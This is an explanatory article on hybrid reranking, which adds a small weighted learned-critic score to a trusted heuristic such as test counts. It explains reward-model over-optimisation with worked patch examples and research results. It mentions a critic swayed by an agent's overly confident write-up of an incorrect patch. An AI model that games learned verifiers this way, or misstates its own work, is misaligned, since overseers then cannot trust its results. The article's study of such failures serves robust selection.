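# Using a learned critic only to break near-ties: hybrid reranking and over-optimisation

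## What are a heuristic ranker, a learned critic and a hybrid reranker?

Hybrid reranking chooses one of several options generated by a computer system. It gives each option two scores and adds them. One score comes from a simple rule whose weaknesses people understand, and the other from a model trained to predict quality. A weight on the model's score sets how much it can affect the choice. If the weight is small, the model's score only decides between options that the rule rates about equally. The weight is kept small because trained models make mistakes, and a system that always takes the top-scoring option tends to pick ones the model has overrated.

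A coding agent is a language model that reads a bug report, edits the program and runs commands until it has a patch, or proposed change to the code. Five runs on the same bug usually produce five different patches, and some will be wrong. These patches are an example of a candidate pool, which is the set of N options generated for one decision. The system can submit only one of them.

The choice of attempt can greatly affect the score. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, built an agent that solved 34.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, with one attempt at each. When they collected 26 attempts per task, at least one was correct for 64.4% of the tasks, so a perfect chooser would have nearly doubled the score without any improvement to the agent. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, pooled the attempts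 of every system on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, and found that choosing perfectly from the pool would solve 98.9% of them. Developers already get part of this gain. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports that the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 77.2% to 82.0% when the company sampled several patches, discarded those that broke the project's existing tests and used an internal scoring model to pick from the rest.

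No chooser is perfect, because the system can't directly measure a candidate's true value (u), which is how good the candidate really is. It has to rely on proxies instead. For a patch, true value depends on whether it fixes the bug, whether it breaks anything else, and whether the project's maintainers would want the code.

A heuristic ranker (h) is a trusted scoring rule, such as a vote count or a hand-written formula. For patches, it usually counts passed tests, which are small programs that run the patched code and check the result. Tests measure behaviour directly, but crudely. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) points out that pass-or-fail results cannot separate two attempts that both succeed or both fail.

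A learned critic (c) is a model trained to predict true value, and is also called a reward model or learned verifier. Shum and colleagues trained one using a common method. They collected thousands of attempts by coding agents, labelled each one according to whether it made the relevant failing tests pass, and trained a language model to read an attempt and answer YES or NO. The critic's score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so it can take any value between 0 and 1. These fine gradations help the critic break ties. A general-purpose model prompted to give whole-number grades often produces ties itself, in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench according to Kwok and colleagues. Some critics only compare candidates with one another. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this removes the need for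 a reliable absolute scale but takes more calls to the model. A hybrid score needs a number for each candidate, so from here on we discuss only critics that give scores.

Critics vary widely in quality. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had critics choose among eight attempts at each task, using only tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. Random choice gave a correct patch 57.9% of the time, and a critic trained only on benchmark data did worse, at 45.6%. The best critic, which also learned from real users' sessions and from labels for 24 kinds of agent and user behaviour, reached 73.8%. Even so, they recommend critics "as one signal among many".

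The simplest way to use a critic is best-of-N, which means generating N candidates and taking the one with the highest critic score. This often helps at first, but selecting too hard on a learned score can lower true value while the score rises, which is called over-optimisation. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy climbed to 79.3% as the pool grew, then dropped to 71.5% by the time the pool held 512 answers. The effect is easiest to see in a toy problem where true value is computable. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (2026) used one in which a point moves across a plane towards a goal, and the value of a move is minus the distance that remains. With each of the contrastive critics, which learn to match actions with goals, larger pools raised the critic score of the selected move and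 lowered its exact value. A critic trained to estimate the value of actions kept choosing well as the pool grew.

### One formula, three policies

The hybrid score of a candidate is

h + λc

where λ, the critic's weight, is a number from zero upwards. The system submits the candidate with the highest total.

Suppose an agent has written five patches for a project with 100 tests. The heuristic score is the number of tests passed, divided by ten. The table also shows each patch's true value out of ten, which the system would not have.

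| Patch | Heuristic (h) | Critic (c) | True value (u) | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 0.3 | 8.5 | **9.0** | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| B | 8.8 | 0.7 | 9.2 | 8.8 | **9.5** | 29.8 |
| C | 6.0 | 0.5 | – | 6.0 | 6.5 | 21.0 |
| D | 5.5 | 0.4 | – | 5.5 | 5.9 | 17.5 |
| E | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | **32.0** |

The critic correctly ranks B above A but is badly wrong about E. A real critic could easily make the second mistake. When Jain and colleagues' critic approved an incorrect patch to SymPy, a mathematics library, they found that it attended most to the agent's positive remarks about how the fix worked. E could be a similar patch, with 80 failing tests and a very confident write-up.

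At λ = 0 the system ranks by the heuristic alone and submits A, which has a true value of 8.5. At λ = 1 the critic term raises B's score by 0.4 relative to A's. This outweighs the two extra tests that A passes, so the system submits B and gains 0.7 in true value. E has the highest critic score in the pool, but its combined score is only 3.0.

At λ = 30 the system submits E, and true value collapses to 1.0. This is the critic choosing alone in all but name. Dividing every total by λ leaves the ranking as it was and turns the formula into h/λ + c, so at λ = 30 the whole seven-point spread between A's and E's heuristic scores shrinks to less than a quarter of a point. As λ grows further the heuristic fades out and the formula becomes plain best-of-N. (C and D cannot win at any weight, because B beats them on both scores, which is why their true values don't matter. The pick moves from A to B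 at a weight of 0.5, and from B to E at about 22.7.)

The margin (m) separates harmless interventions by the critic from dangerous ones. It is the smallest gap in heuristic score at which one candidate counts as clearly better than another. Two candidates closer than the margin are a near-tie. With a margin of one point, A and B are a near-tie, C and D are another, and every other pair is clear-cut. Any margin above 0.5 and up to 2.8 gives the same result. An override happens when the critic causes the system to choose a candidate over one with a clearly better heuristic score. Choosing E at λ = 30 is an override because all four other patches have clearly better heuristic scores, but choosing B at λ = 1 is not, because A and B are a near-tie.

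This example favours the method because its critic is right about the near-tie and wrong where the heuristic scores are far apart. A real critic can get near-ties wrong too, but in this example wrongly preferring A to B would lose only 0.7, while choosing E over A loses 7.5.

A weight of 1 is small only because of the units in this example. If the same critic reported percentages (30, 70, 50, 40 and 100), λ = 1 would give B 78.8 and E 102.0, and E would win. Adding a constant to every critic score, however, would not change the ranking. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies the same selection problem in robots that search over possible movements. It reports that the harm comes from errors that differ between candidate plans, since an error shared by all of them does not affect which one is chosen.

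Combining ranks instead of scores avoids the problem of units. *Neuro-Evolved Heuristics for Variable Gapped Common Subsequence Identification* (2026) does this for a string-matching problem. It takes a weighted average of each candidate's rank under a learned score and its rank under a hand-made bound, because the raw numbers may differ in scale. However, ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores. A's lead of 0.2 over B and B's lead of 2.8 over C both become a difference of one rank, so a system that uses only ranks cannot distinguish a near-tie from a clear win.

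All three policies resemble ones used in working software. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, added a feature in which a model judges all the parallel attempts and recommends a winner, which is close to using the critic alone. Bernstein's *Best-of-N delegation*, the documentation of an open-source tool for running coding agents, describes a hybrid that combines a weighted sum of test results, code-style checks, patch size and running time with a ranking from a cheap model judge. The closest match to h + λc is the scoring rule in R2E-Gym, where h is the number of tests a patch passes, c lies between 0 and 1, and λ is 1, so the critic can never add more to the score than one passed test does. Jain and colleagues describe the critic's role as separating patches with tied test scores. However, the system first uses the critic to remove every patch outside its top few, which can eliminate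 a patch that passes more tests than any that remain.

Shum and colleagues also used the same sum to train a coding agent by trial and error. They rewarded each attempt with the critic's score, adding 1 if the attempt resolved the issue and subtracting 0.5 if it never finished. An attempt that finished without resolving the issue received only the critic's score. A resolved attempt therefore always earned at least as much as an unresolved one. The gap between a finished but unresolved attempt and an unfinished one was only 0.5, so the critic could reverse their order.

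### What makes a heuristic "trusted"

Calling the heuristic trusted means that people know what kinds of mistakes it makes, that those mistakes are limited in size, and that they did not arise from training on the same data as the critic. A heuristic can meet these conditions and still be inaccurate.

In the five-patch example, the heuristic is off by 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and a full point for E. If no score is off by more than a point, any two patches more than two points apart must be in the right order, but a gap of 0.2 is almost no evidence of which patch is better. A second opinion could therefore help in ordering A and B, but not A and E.

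Even real tests can be trusted more than their accuracy warrants. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents. About half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests would not have been merged, even after adjusting for how strict the reviewers were (they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged). Some were rejected for code quality, but others did not work. Thin tests are part of the problem. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the hand-written tests in the original SWE-bench often let through patches that leave the issue unresolved. METR also looked at 27 issues and found valid patches that the tests had rejected on only one of them. That is a small sample, but it suggests that failing the tests is strong evidence against a patch,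 while passing is rather weak evidence for it.

The figures do not hold for every set of tests. An agent facing a new bug has no hidden benchmark tests and may have to write its own. Jain and colleagues found that, for most problems, fewer than 20% of model-written tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked incorrect ones. For a small share of problems, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

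A simple rule isn't necessarily reliable, either. Choosing the shortest patch is one of the simplest possible rules, and in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) it scored 62.8% on patches from one model and 29.4% on patches from another. The only cost-free rule in the paper that beat random choice on all four pools used similarity between patches. A heuristic's errors are not well understood if its error rate depends this heavily on which model wrote the candidates.

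The heuristic's independence from the critic is the hardest condition to check. Bakshi and Bose tuned their robot planner's search with 100 pairs of plans ranked from better to worse, and warn that such a check cannot reveal a bias that the scorer shares with the person doing the ranking. There is a similar risk with patches. Shum and colleagues labelled their critic's training data with test results, so the critic had little chance to learn about flaws that tests usually miss, such as clumsy code that works. If the heuristic is also a count of passed tests, both scores can favour a bad patch because they miss the same flaw, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

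## Why do results get worse when the critic chooses alone?

If a critic's scores are on the same scale as true value, each score is the candidate's true value plus the critic's error. A candidate can score highest because it is good, because the critic overrated it, or for both reasons, so the winner tends to be more overrated than the average candidate.

In the five-patch example, multiplying the critic's scores by ten puts them on roughly the same scale as true value. Patch E then scores 10 but is worth 1, an error of +9, while patch B scores 7 but is worth 9.2, an error of −2.2. Best-of-N picks E, which is 8.2 worse than B. The loss could not have been more than 11.2, the difference between the two errors, because E can win only if it scores at least as high as B. The general rule, given in *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), is that the loss from taking a critic's favourite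 instead of the best candidate is at most the range of the critic's errors across the pool.

A larger pool usually contains better candidates, but also more ones that the critic overrates. Which effect matters more depends on the kind of mistake the critic makes.

### When the mistakes are only noise

Suppose the critic's errors are random and unrelated to how good a candidate is. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this situation for people who estimate the value of several options and take the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are all worth exactly zero, where each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85,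 so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. With 30 options the gap is about 2. Someone who picked an option before seeing any estimates would have no reason to expect disappointment.

A buyer can be disappointed without having chosen badly. In the illustration, the buyer loses nothing because all the options are equally good. When the options differ, the highest estimate is still the best guide available. In a 2007 correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler replaced some of their simulated figures but kept the finding that disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

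If true values and mistakes both follow normal distributions and are independent, the real share of a winner's lead is

variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of mistakes)

When the two variances are equal, half of any lead over the average score is real and half is luck. A larger pool produces a larger lead, so true value keeps rising, but more slowly than the score.

With other kinds of noise, a few enormous mistakes can wipe out nearly all of the gain. But as long as the mistakes are unrelated to true value, choosing by critic score can't be worse on average than choosing at random. This is because if one candidate gets better while every mistake stays the same, its chance of being chosen can't go down. So a critic that does worse than random over many decisions must be overrating bad candidates in particular.

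### When the critic is wrong about unusual candidates

A trained critic is most likely to go wrong on candidates unlike the ones it learned from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a critic may learn that longer is better without limit. This does little harm on ordinary answers, but a search through thousands will find the few that are absurdly long.

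*Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* gives the probability that a pool of N candidates contains at least one bad candidate that outscores everything else. If such candidates make up a fraction p of all candidates, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows, however small p is.

The table below compares two imaginary critics. Ordinary candidates have true values with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The noisy critic adds a random error with the same standard deviation to each score. The blind-spot critic scores ordinary candidates perfectly, but one candidate in 200 has a true value of −3 and gets the top score.

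| Pool size | Noisy critic: winner's score | Noisy critic: winner's true value | Blind-spot critic: chance of a bad winner | Blind-spot critic: winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 2.5% | 1.06 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 9.5% | 1.40 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 39% | 0.34 |
| 500 | 4.29 | 2.15 | 92% | −2.51 |

The noisy critic's winners are always worse than their scores suggest, but they keep improving as the pool grows. The blind-spot critic chooses better than the noisy one from pools of 5 and 20, but very badly from a pool of 500. An ordinary accuracy test on random pairs of candidates would not reveal this, because the blind-spot critic puts only about 1% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 25% for the noisy critic.

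Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall on real language models. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in and treated its scores as true value. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained critics of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then ran best-of-N with each critic and checked the winners against the large model. True value rose at first and later fell, following the formula

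gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers from what the language model normally writes, and α and β are constants fitted to each critic. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on pools of up to 60,000. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. For example, if the best pool size were 10, choosing from a pool of about 740 would be no better than taking a single answer at random.

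The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the critic's training data, because normally distributed noise would have given a steady rise. Larger critics had smaller values of β, which fits this explanation. The experiment leaves out the error that arises when a model standing in for people is wrong about what they want.

### How fast can the harm grow?

Later work has tried to bound the damage without knowing which answers the critic misjudges. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assume only that the critic's mean squared error is small over the answers the language model normally produces. A critic can meet this condition and still badly misjudge a few rare answers.

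Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw, because the answer has only N chances to appear. Selection can therefore multiply the critic's mean squared error by at most N, and its root-mean-square error by at most √N. If a critic's root-mean-square error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, its average error on the chosen answer could be as high as 0.1 with a pool of four, 0.5 with a pool of 100, and 1, the whole scale, with a pool of 400.

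Huang and colleagues also proved that, for large pools, the loss does grow with √N in some cases, apart from logarithmic factors. Small pools, on the other hand, may contain no good answer. Even with the best pool size, the loss that best-of-N can guarantee is proportional to the critic's error raised to the power 2/3, while the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to the error itself. For an error of 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constant factors.

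Their alternative draws an answer at random, giving more weight to those that score further above a threshold. The weights are capped to limit how much more likely any answer can become, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as the pool grows. They tested it on answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, to the GSM8K problems. With the smallest of four critics, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the alternative raised it by 0.9%. With the largest critic, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the alternative by 12.4%. The test favoured the alternative, because they tuned its level of caution but kept best-of-N at 8,192 answers. The alternative's safeguards may be unnecessary when the critic is good enough, at least on this kind of problem.

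A second analysis co-written by Block, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), is more favourable to best-of-N. Sriraman and Block judge a method by its win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats a single random answer from the same language model. They change the assumption about the critic to match, requiring that it rarely disagree with the true order of two typical answers. Under these terms, best-of-N with a well-chosen pool size N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Too large a pool still makes results worse, and the part of their bound that covers this harm grows roughly as N times the rate of disagreement.

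The verdicts differ because win rate ignores the size of a loss. The worst cases in the earlier analysis depend on rare answers whose true value is very different from the rest, and these hardly affect a count of wins. Win rate makes sense for chatbot replies, where people can often say which of two they prefer but not by how much. It is a poor measure for patches, because a patch that corrupts a customer's database would count the same as a patch that loses over a clumsy variable name. Sriraman and Block themselves show that a low rate of disagreement doesn't guarantee a good average true value.

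Both analyses describe the worst case and can greatly overestimate the harm from ordinary noise. The noisy critic in the table gets a quarter of pairs wrong, so the win-rate bound is useless for pools of about four or more. Yet the critic's choices keep improving as the pool grows to 500 and beyond.

Sriraman and Block also propose a simple repair, picking at random from the top few per cent of the pool instead of taking the top candidate. Suppose the blind-spot critic ranks a pool of 500 and we pick at random from its top 25. The bad candidates still rank first, but they make up only about a tenth of the 25. The average true value is about 1.6, compared with −2.5 for the top candidate alone and 1.4 for best-of-20.

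A critic trained on more data can also handle a larger pool, though the gains are small. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) updated the 2022 experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter model as a stand-in for human judgement and pools of up to 8,192. They trained critics on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest average true value that each reached at any pool size. This peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root is only 1.4 times as large for 300,000 comparisons as for 600.

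Aouad and colleagues also derived the same curve as an upper limit for any training method, assuming that the true values of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. The measurements don't determine the exact curve. For the smallest critic, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). Growth in proportion to the data fitted badly, at 0.571, so the evidence that improvement is slow is much stronger than the evidence for the exact curve.

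### Critics that chose badly

The contrastive critics in the moving-point problem show the blind-spot pattern most clearly. All the training moves came from inside a small disc, while the candidates came from both inside and outside it. The best possible move was always inside. With 256 candidates, a random choice was on average 0.570 worse than the best move in the pool. The plain contrastive critic's choice was 0.978 worse, and 94% of its picks lay outside the disc, versus 71% of the pool. The choice of the critic trained to estimate the value of actions was 0.078 worse, and 1% of its picks lay outside the disc.

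A contrastive critic with bounded scores lost 0.644, but its results varied so much between training runs that it may be no worse than random. On eight simulated robot tasks, both of these contrastive designs scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on the usual test, which measures whether a critic can match actions with the goals they lead to. Best-of-N requires ranking several actions for the same goal, which that test doesn't involve.

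The practical loss was smaller in a simulated maze. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* reports that the value-trained critic's chosen moves improved the eventual return by 0.012 over a random move, and the plain contrastive critic's by 0.007. Only one move differed in each trial, and the same controller took over afterwards, so it had plenty of opportunity to recover from a poor choice.

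A coding agent can't try again once it has submitted a patch, and critics have failed at this task even with very small pools of attempts. Wang and colleagues trained one critic only to predict success, which they measured by how much of an agent's code survived into the final version of a project. When choosing among four attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it beat random choice by 7.0 percentage points, but on attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 it was 8.1 points worse than random. They conclude that it had learned cues specific to one model's attempts. A critic that also learned their 24 behaviour labels had a smaller gain over random choice on Sonnet, 3.9 points, but it also beat random choice on Opus, by 2.6 points.

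On the two models' pooled attempts, the success-only critic solved 65.3% of tasks with two candidates, 68.7% with four and 63.6% with eight. Random choice solved about 58% throughout. This looks like over-optimisation within a pool of eight, but there were only 148 tasks, so the drop from four candidates to eight amounts to seven or eight tasks.

The critic trained only on benchmark data picked correct patches less often than random choice did, yet when given one successful and one failed attempt, it scored the successful one higher 59% of the time. This may be because the two attempts can come from different tasks. A critic can do well on such pairs by recognising easy tasks, which doesn't help it choose between attempts at the same task.

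A pool can also be difficult because of how a system produced it. Liu and colleagues tested a world model, which predicts the outcome of a series of actions, on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The critic's score was the predicted distance from a target, so lower was better. At each of 300 saved moments, they took eight plans from each of three sources, ran all 24 from the same starting state, and compared the predictions with the results.

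| Source of plans | Rank correlation with outcomes | Picked the best of eight (chance: 12.5%) | Average over-optimism | Actual error of chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 1.2 | 23.0 |
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 17.4 | 24.3 |

Gradient search starts from random plans and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the predicted result. By the end, the world model's ranking of these plans was no better than chance. Some of the drop might be because plans that have all been through the same search may be closer in quality and so harder to rank, but the over-optimism is hard to explain that way. In a separate test at 720 moments, Liu and colleagues found that the first 10 steps of search cut the actual error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps the error was 23.4, while over-optimism had risen from 8.6 to 16.7, so the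 later steps were mostly finding mistakes in the world model.

The searched plans still led to better choices than the recorded actions, because nobody had aimed the recorded actions at the target. The best results came from using the world model only to choose. Picking from 100 learned proposals without any search gave an actual error of 20.2.

Yu and colleagues tried to fix best-of-N by penalising unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the critic's internal features on ordinary GSM8K answers. If it predicts them badly for a new answer, that answer is probably unlike the ordinary ones, so the method subtracts a penalty from its score. The table gives the accuracy at the best pool size, then with 512 answers.

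| Benchmark | Critic alone | Critic with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks, although the network was trained only on GSM8K answers. The penalty's link to the critic mattered, since a version that predicted the features of a random network did much less to prevent the fall on GSM8K.

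The last column shows the results of using the penalty alone, which means choosing the most ordinary-looking answer and ignoring the critic's score. This beat the critic on every benchmark, and on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard it also beat the combination. Adding the critic's score to the penalty helped only on GSM8K, where Yu and colleagues tried six ways of dividing the weight between the two scores. With 512 answers, accuracy was 71.2% with the critic alone and 79.8% with the penalty alone. The best result, 81.0%, came from giving the critic a fifth of the weight.

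## How small must the weight be to prevent overrides?

A hybrid score limits how far one inflated critic score can lift a bad candidate, whereas best-of-N has no such limit. The critic contributes λc to each candidate's score, and critic scores in a pool differ by at most the critic range (B), the largest score minus the smallest. The critic can therefore move one candidate relative to another by at most λB.

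### The guarantee, line by line

Call the heuristic's favourite F and the candidate with the highest hybrid score P. Then:

1. h(P) + λc(P) ≥ h(F) + λc(F), because P has the highest total.
2. h(P) ≥ h(F) − λ(c(P) − c(F)), after moving the critic's terms to the right.
3. h(P) ≥ h(F) − λB, because c(P) − c(F) is at most B.

So the pick's heuristic score is within λB of the best in the pool. A candidate that trails the favourite by the margin m or more cannot win if λB is less than m, which means

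λ < m/B

A winner less than m behind the favourite is also less than m behind every other candidate, so a weight below this threshold prevents all overrides.

To draw conclusions about true value, we also need to know how wrong the heuristic can be. Suppose its score is within ε of the true value for every candidate, and let T be the candidate with the highest true value.

1. u(P) ≥ h(P) − ε, because the heuristic overrates P by at most ε.
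2. h(P) ≥ h(F) − λB, from the first derivation.
3. h(F) ≥ h(T), because F has the highest heuristic score.
4. h(T) ≥ u(T) − ε, because the heuristic underrates T by at most ε.

Chaining the four lines gives

u(P) ≥ u(T) − 2ε − λB

When λ is zero, this becomes the guarantee for the heuristic alone, u(T) − 2ε. Adding the critic lowers that guarantee by λB.

Neither derivation depends on the critic's accuracy. Both hold even if the scores are random or chosen by an attacker who wants the worst patch to win. They don't depend on the size of the pool either, so a thousand extra candidates make no difference as long as the critic's range stays the same.

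When the critic chooses alone, by contrast, the worst case grows roughly with the square root of the pool size. In Bakshi and Bose's version of that result, the critic may overrate the best-scoring of 256 plans, relative to the average plan, by about 16 times the error spread, measured as a standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an error spread of about a fifth of the spread in scores is then enough to remove any guarantee that the top plan beats the average one. (The comparison slightly flatters the hybrid, since a known range is stronger information than a known standard deviation.)

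The λB bound does not cover how well the critic chooses among near-ties. If ten patches pass the same number of tests, any weight above zero leaves the choice among them entirely to the critic. With ε at one point, their true values can differ by up to two points. So a hybrid with a tiny weight can do noticeably worse than the heuristic happened to do on the same pool, even though its guarantee is almost the same.

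### The five patches again

In the five-patch example, the critic's scores run from 0.3 to 1.0, so their range B is 0.7. Protecting a margin of 2 requires a weight below 2/0.7, or about 2.9. If we know only that the critic's scores lie between 0 and 1, we have to use a range of 1, and the weight must stay below 2. The critic can still be useful under either limit, because patch B overtakes patch A at a weight of 0.5.

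The table assumes that the heuristic is within one point of the true value for all five patches. The best patch is worth 9.2, so choosing by the heuristic alone guarantees a patch worth at least 7.2.

| Weight (λ) | Largest possible swing (λB) | Guaranteed true value | Winner | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.2 | A | 8.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 6.5 | B | 9.2 |
| 2.8 | 1.96 | 5.2 | B | 9.2 |
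| 10 | 7 | 0.2 | B | 9.2 |
| 30 | 21 | none | E | 1.0 |

The disastrous patch E wins only if the weight is above about 22.7, eight times the limit of 2.9. The gap is this large partly because patch E is 6.8 points behind patch B on the heuristic, 3.4 times the margin we set out to protect. The critic also rates patch B fairly highly, so E's lead on the critic's score is only 0.3, less than half the range.

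The limit has to cover pools where neither of these things is true. Suppose patch B were missing and E had a heuristic score of 7.0. The favourite, A, would then have the lowest critic score in the pool, and E, exactly two points behind on the heuristic, would have the highest. At a weight of 2.9, A would total 9.87 and E would total 9.90, so E would win. The limit is exactly right for this pool but stricter than necessary for most others.

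In the original pool, at a weight of 2.8, an attacker who chose all five critic scores within a range of 0.7 could shift the totals by at most 1.96. Patch C is three points behind A, so the attacker could only decide between A and B. The worst result would be A, whose true value of 8.5 is above the general guarantee of 5.2. The guarantee is lower because it allows for a heuristic that underrates the best patch and overrates the winner by a full point each.

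A weight somewhat over the limit doesn't make an override certain. The chance depends on the pool, so the number of candidates matters again. Suppose a favourite has several rivals, all exactly two points behind, and the critic's scores are random numbers between 0 and 1. The table gives the chance that one of the rivals wins.

| Number of rivals | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 6% | 13% |
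| 10 | 0% | 24% | 41% |
| 100 | 0% | 32% | 49% |

A critic with some skill would do better than this, and most pools don't have a hundred candidates at the margin. A developer who accepts an occasional override may well prefer a weight above m/B, and the weight that is best on average can be much higher.

### When the sum amounts to strict tie-breaking

Some developers want the critic to have no say unless the heuristic scores are exactly equal. A weighted sum can do this if the heuristic score moves in steps. Let δ be the size of one step. Two different heuristic scores are then at least δ apart, so if

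λB < δ

the critic can never make up the difference. It decides only between candidates with identical heuristic scores.

In the five-patch example, one test is worth 0.1, so strict tie-breaking needs a weight below 0.14, or below 0.1 if we use the critic's nominal range of 1. With a weight that small, the system picks patch A, because its two extra passed tests outweigh any difference in critic scores, and it loses the 0.7 in true value that patch B would have added. The R2E-Gym rule is on the boundary, since a patch that passes one fewer test can tie only if the critic gives it exactly 1 and the other patch exactly 0.

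Researchers in optimisation call this kind of strict priority lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. They have long asked when a weighted sum can reproduce it, and *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982) gave the weights their usual name. Sherali and Soyster (1983), in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming*, proved that suitable finite weights always exist for linear problems, where the goals and constraints are all linear. Scores in such problems can take any value, but the best solutions are at the corners of the allowed region, and there are finitely many corners. The smallest gap between the values of two corners therefore serves as δ.

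Finding a small enough weight is much harder than knowing that one exists. Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev, in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Linear Programming using Grossone Methodology*, note that the search can take longer than optimising one goal after another. They compute with infinitesimally small weights instead. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) gives an explicit formula for problems with whole-number coefficients. The formula weights each goal at least 3Δs times as heavily as the next, where Δ is the largest determinant, ignoring sign, of any square block of the constraint table, and s is the largest sum of absolute coefficients in any one goal. Determinants grow quickly, and the weights in the paper's construction are exponentially large. Commercial software usually lets users either add up weighted goals or optimise the goals in order. Gurobi's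 *Working With Multiple Objective* describes these as "blended" and "hierarchical" modes.

A reranker that only has to break exact ties doesn't need a weight. It can sort the candidates by heuristic score, then sort any tied ones by critic score.

A continuous heuristic score, such as running time, has no smallest step. The gap between the top two candidates can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed weight reproduces strict priority on every pool. Strict priority would be a poor rule here anyway. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from planning for self-driving cars, where lower costs are better. One plan costs 3.005 on the more important goal and 100 on the lesser one, while another costs 3.006 and 2. Strict priority picks the first plan because it is better by 0.001 on the more important goal, even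 though it is worse by 98 on the lesser one.

Their remedy is to round each cost into a few levels before comparing. In their example a car has to get past a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision comes first, making progress second and staying in lane third. Collision has two levels (0 and 1), progress has seven (0 to 6) and lane-keeping has four (0 to 3). The total cost of a plan is

32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

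The lane term is at most 3, less than one step of progress (4). Progress and lane together are at most 27, less than one step of collision (32). Each comparison applies the λB < δ test at one level. The penalty is 5 for overtaking and then returning to the lane, 20 for staying in lane while making little progress, and 48 for a plan that ends in a collision.

Rounding sometimes reverses the strict order on purpose. In the example, one plan makes slightly more progress than another but strays further from its lane. Rounding gives both the same progress level, so the plan with better lane-keeping wins. Halder and colleagues also checked how far rounding moves the answer from strict priority on 10,000 random test problems. The difference shrank as they added levels, and a limited number of levels was enough for a close match. A close match may be the wrong target for a reranker, because coarser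 levels give the critic more near-ties to settle.

### Keeping the critic's range fixed

The limit m/B can be used only if B is known. A critic that outputs a probability, like the one Shum and colleagues trained, has a range of at most 1, but many other critics have unbounded scores. Bakshi and Bose note that labels showing which of two options people prefer determine a critic's scores only up to scale and offset. The offset doesn't affect B, but the scale multiplies it. Retraining a critic could therefore double its range without changing the order of any pair, and a previously safe weight could then be too large.

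Search engines have the same difficulty when they add a keyword-matching score to a language model's score. In *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022) explain that the range of the keyword score depends on the query, including how many words it contains, so a constant weight has a different effect on each query. The heuristic can cause similar trouble in a coding agent. If h is the raw number of passed tests, a one-point margin is a tenth of a 10-test suite but a thousandth of a 1,000-test suite.

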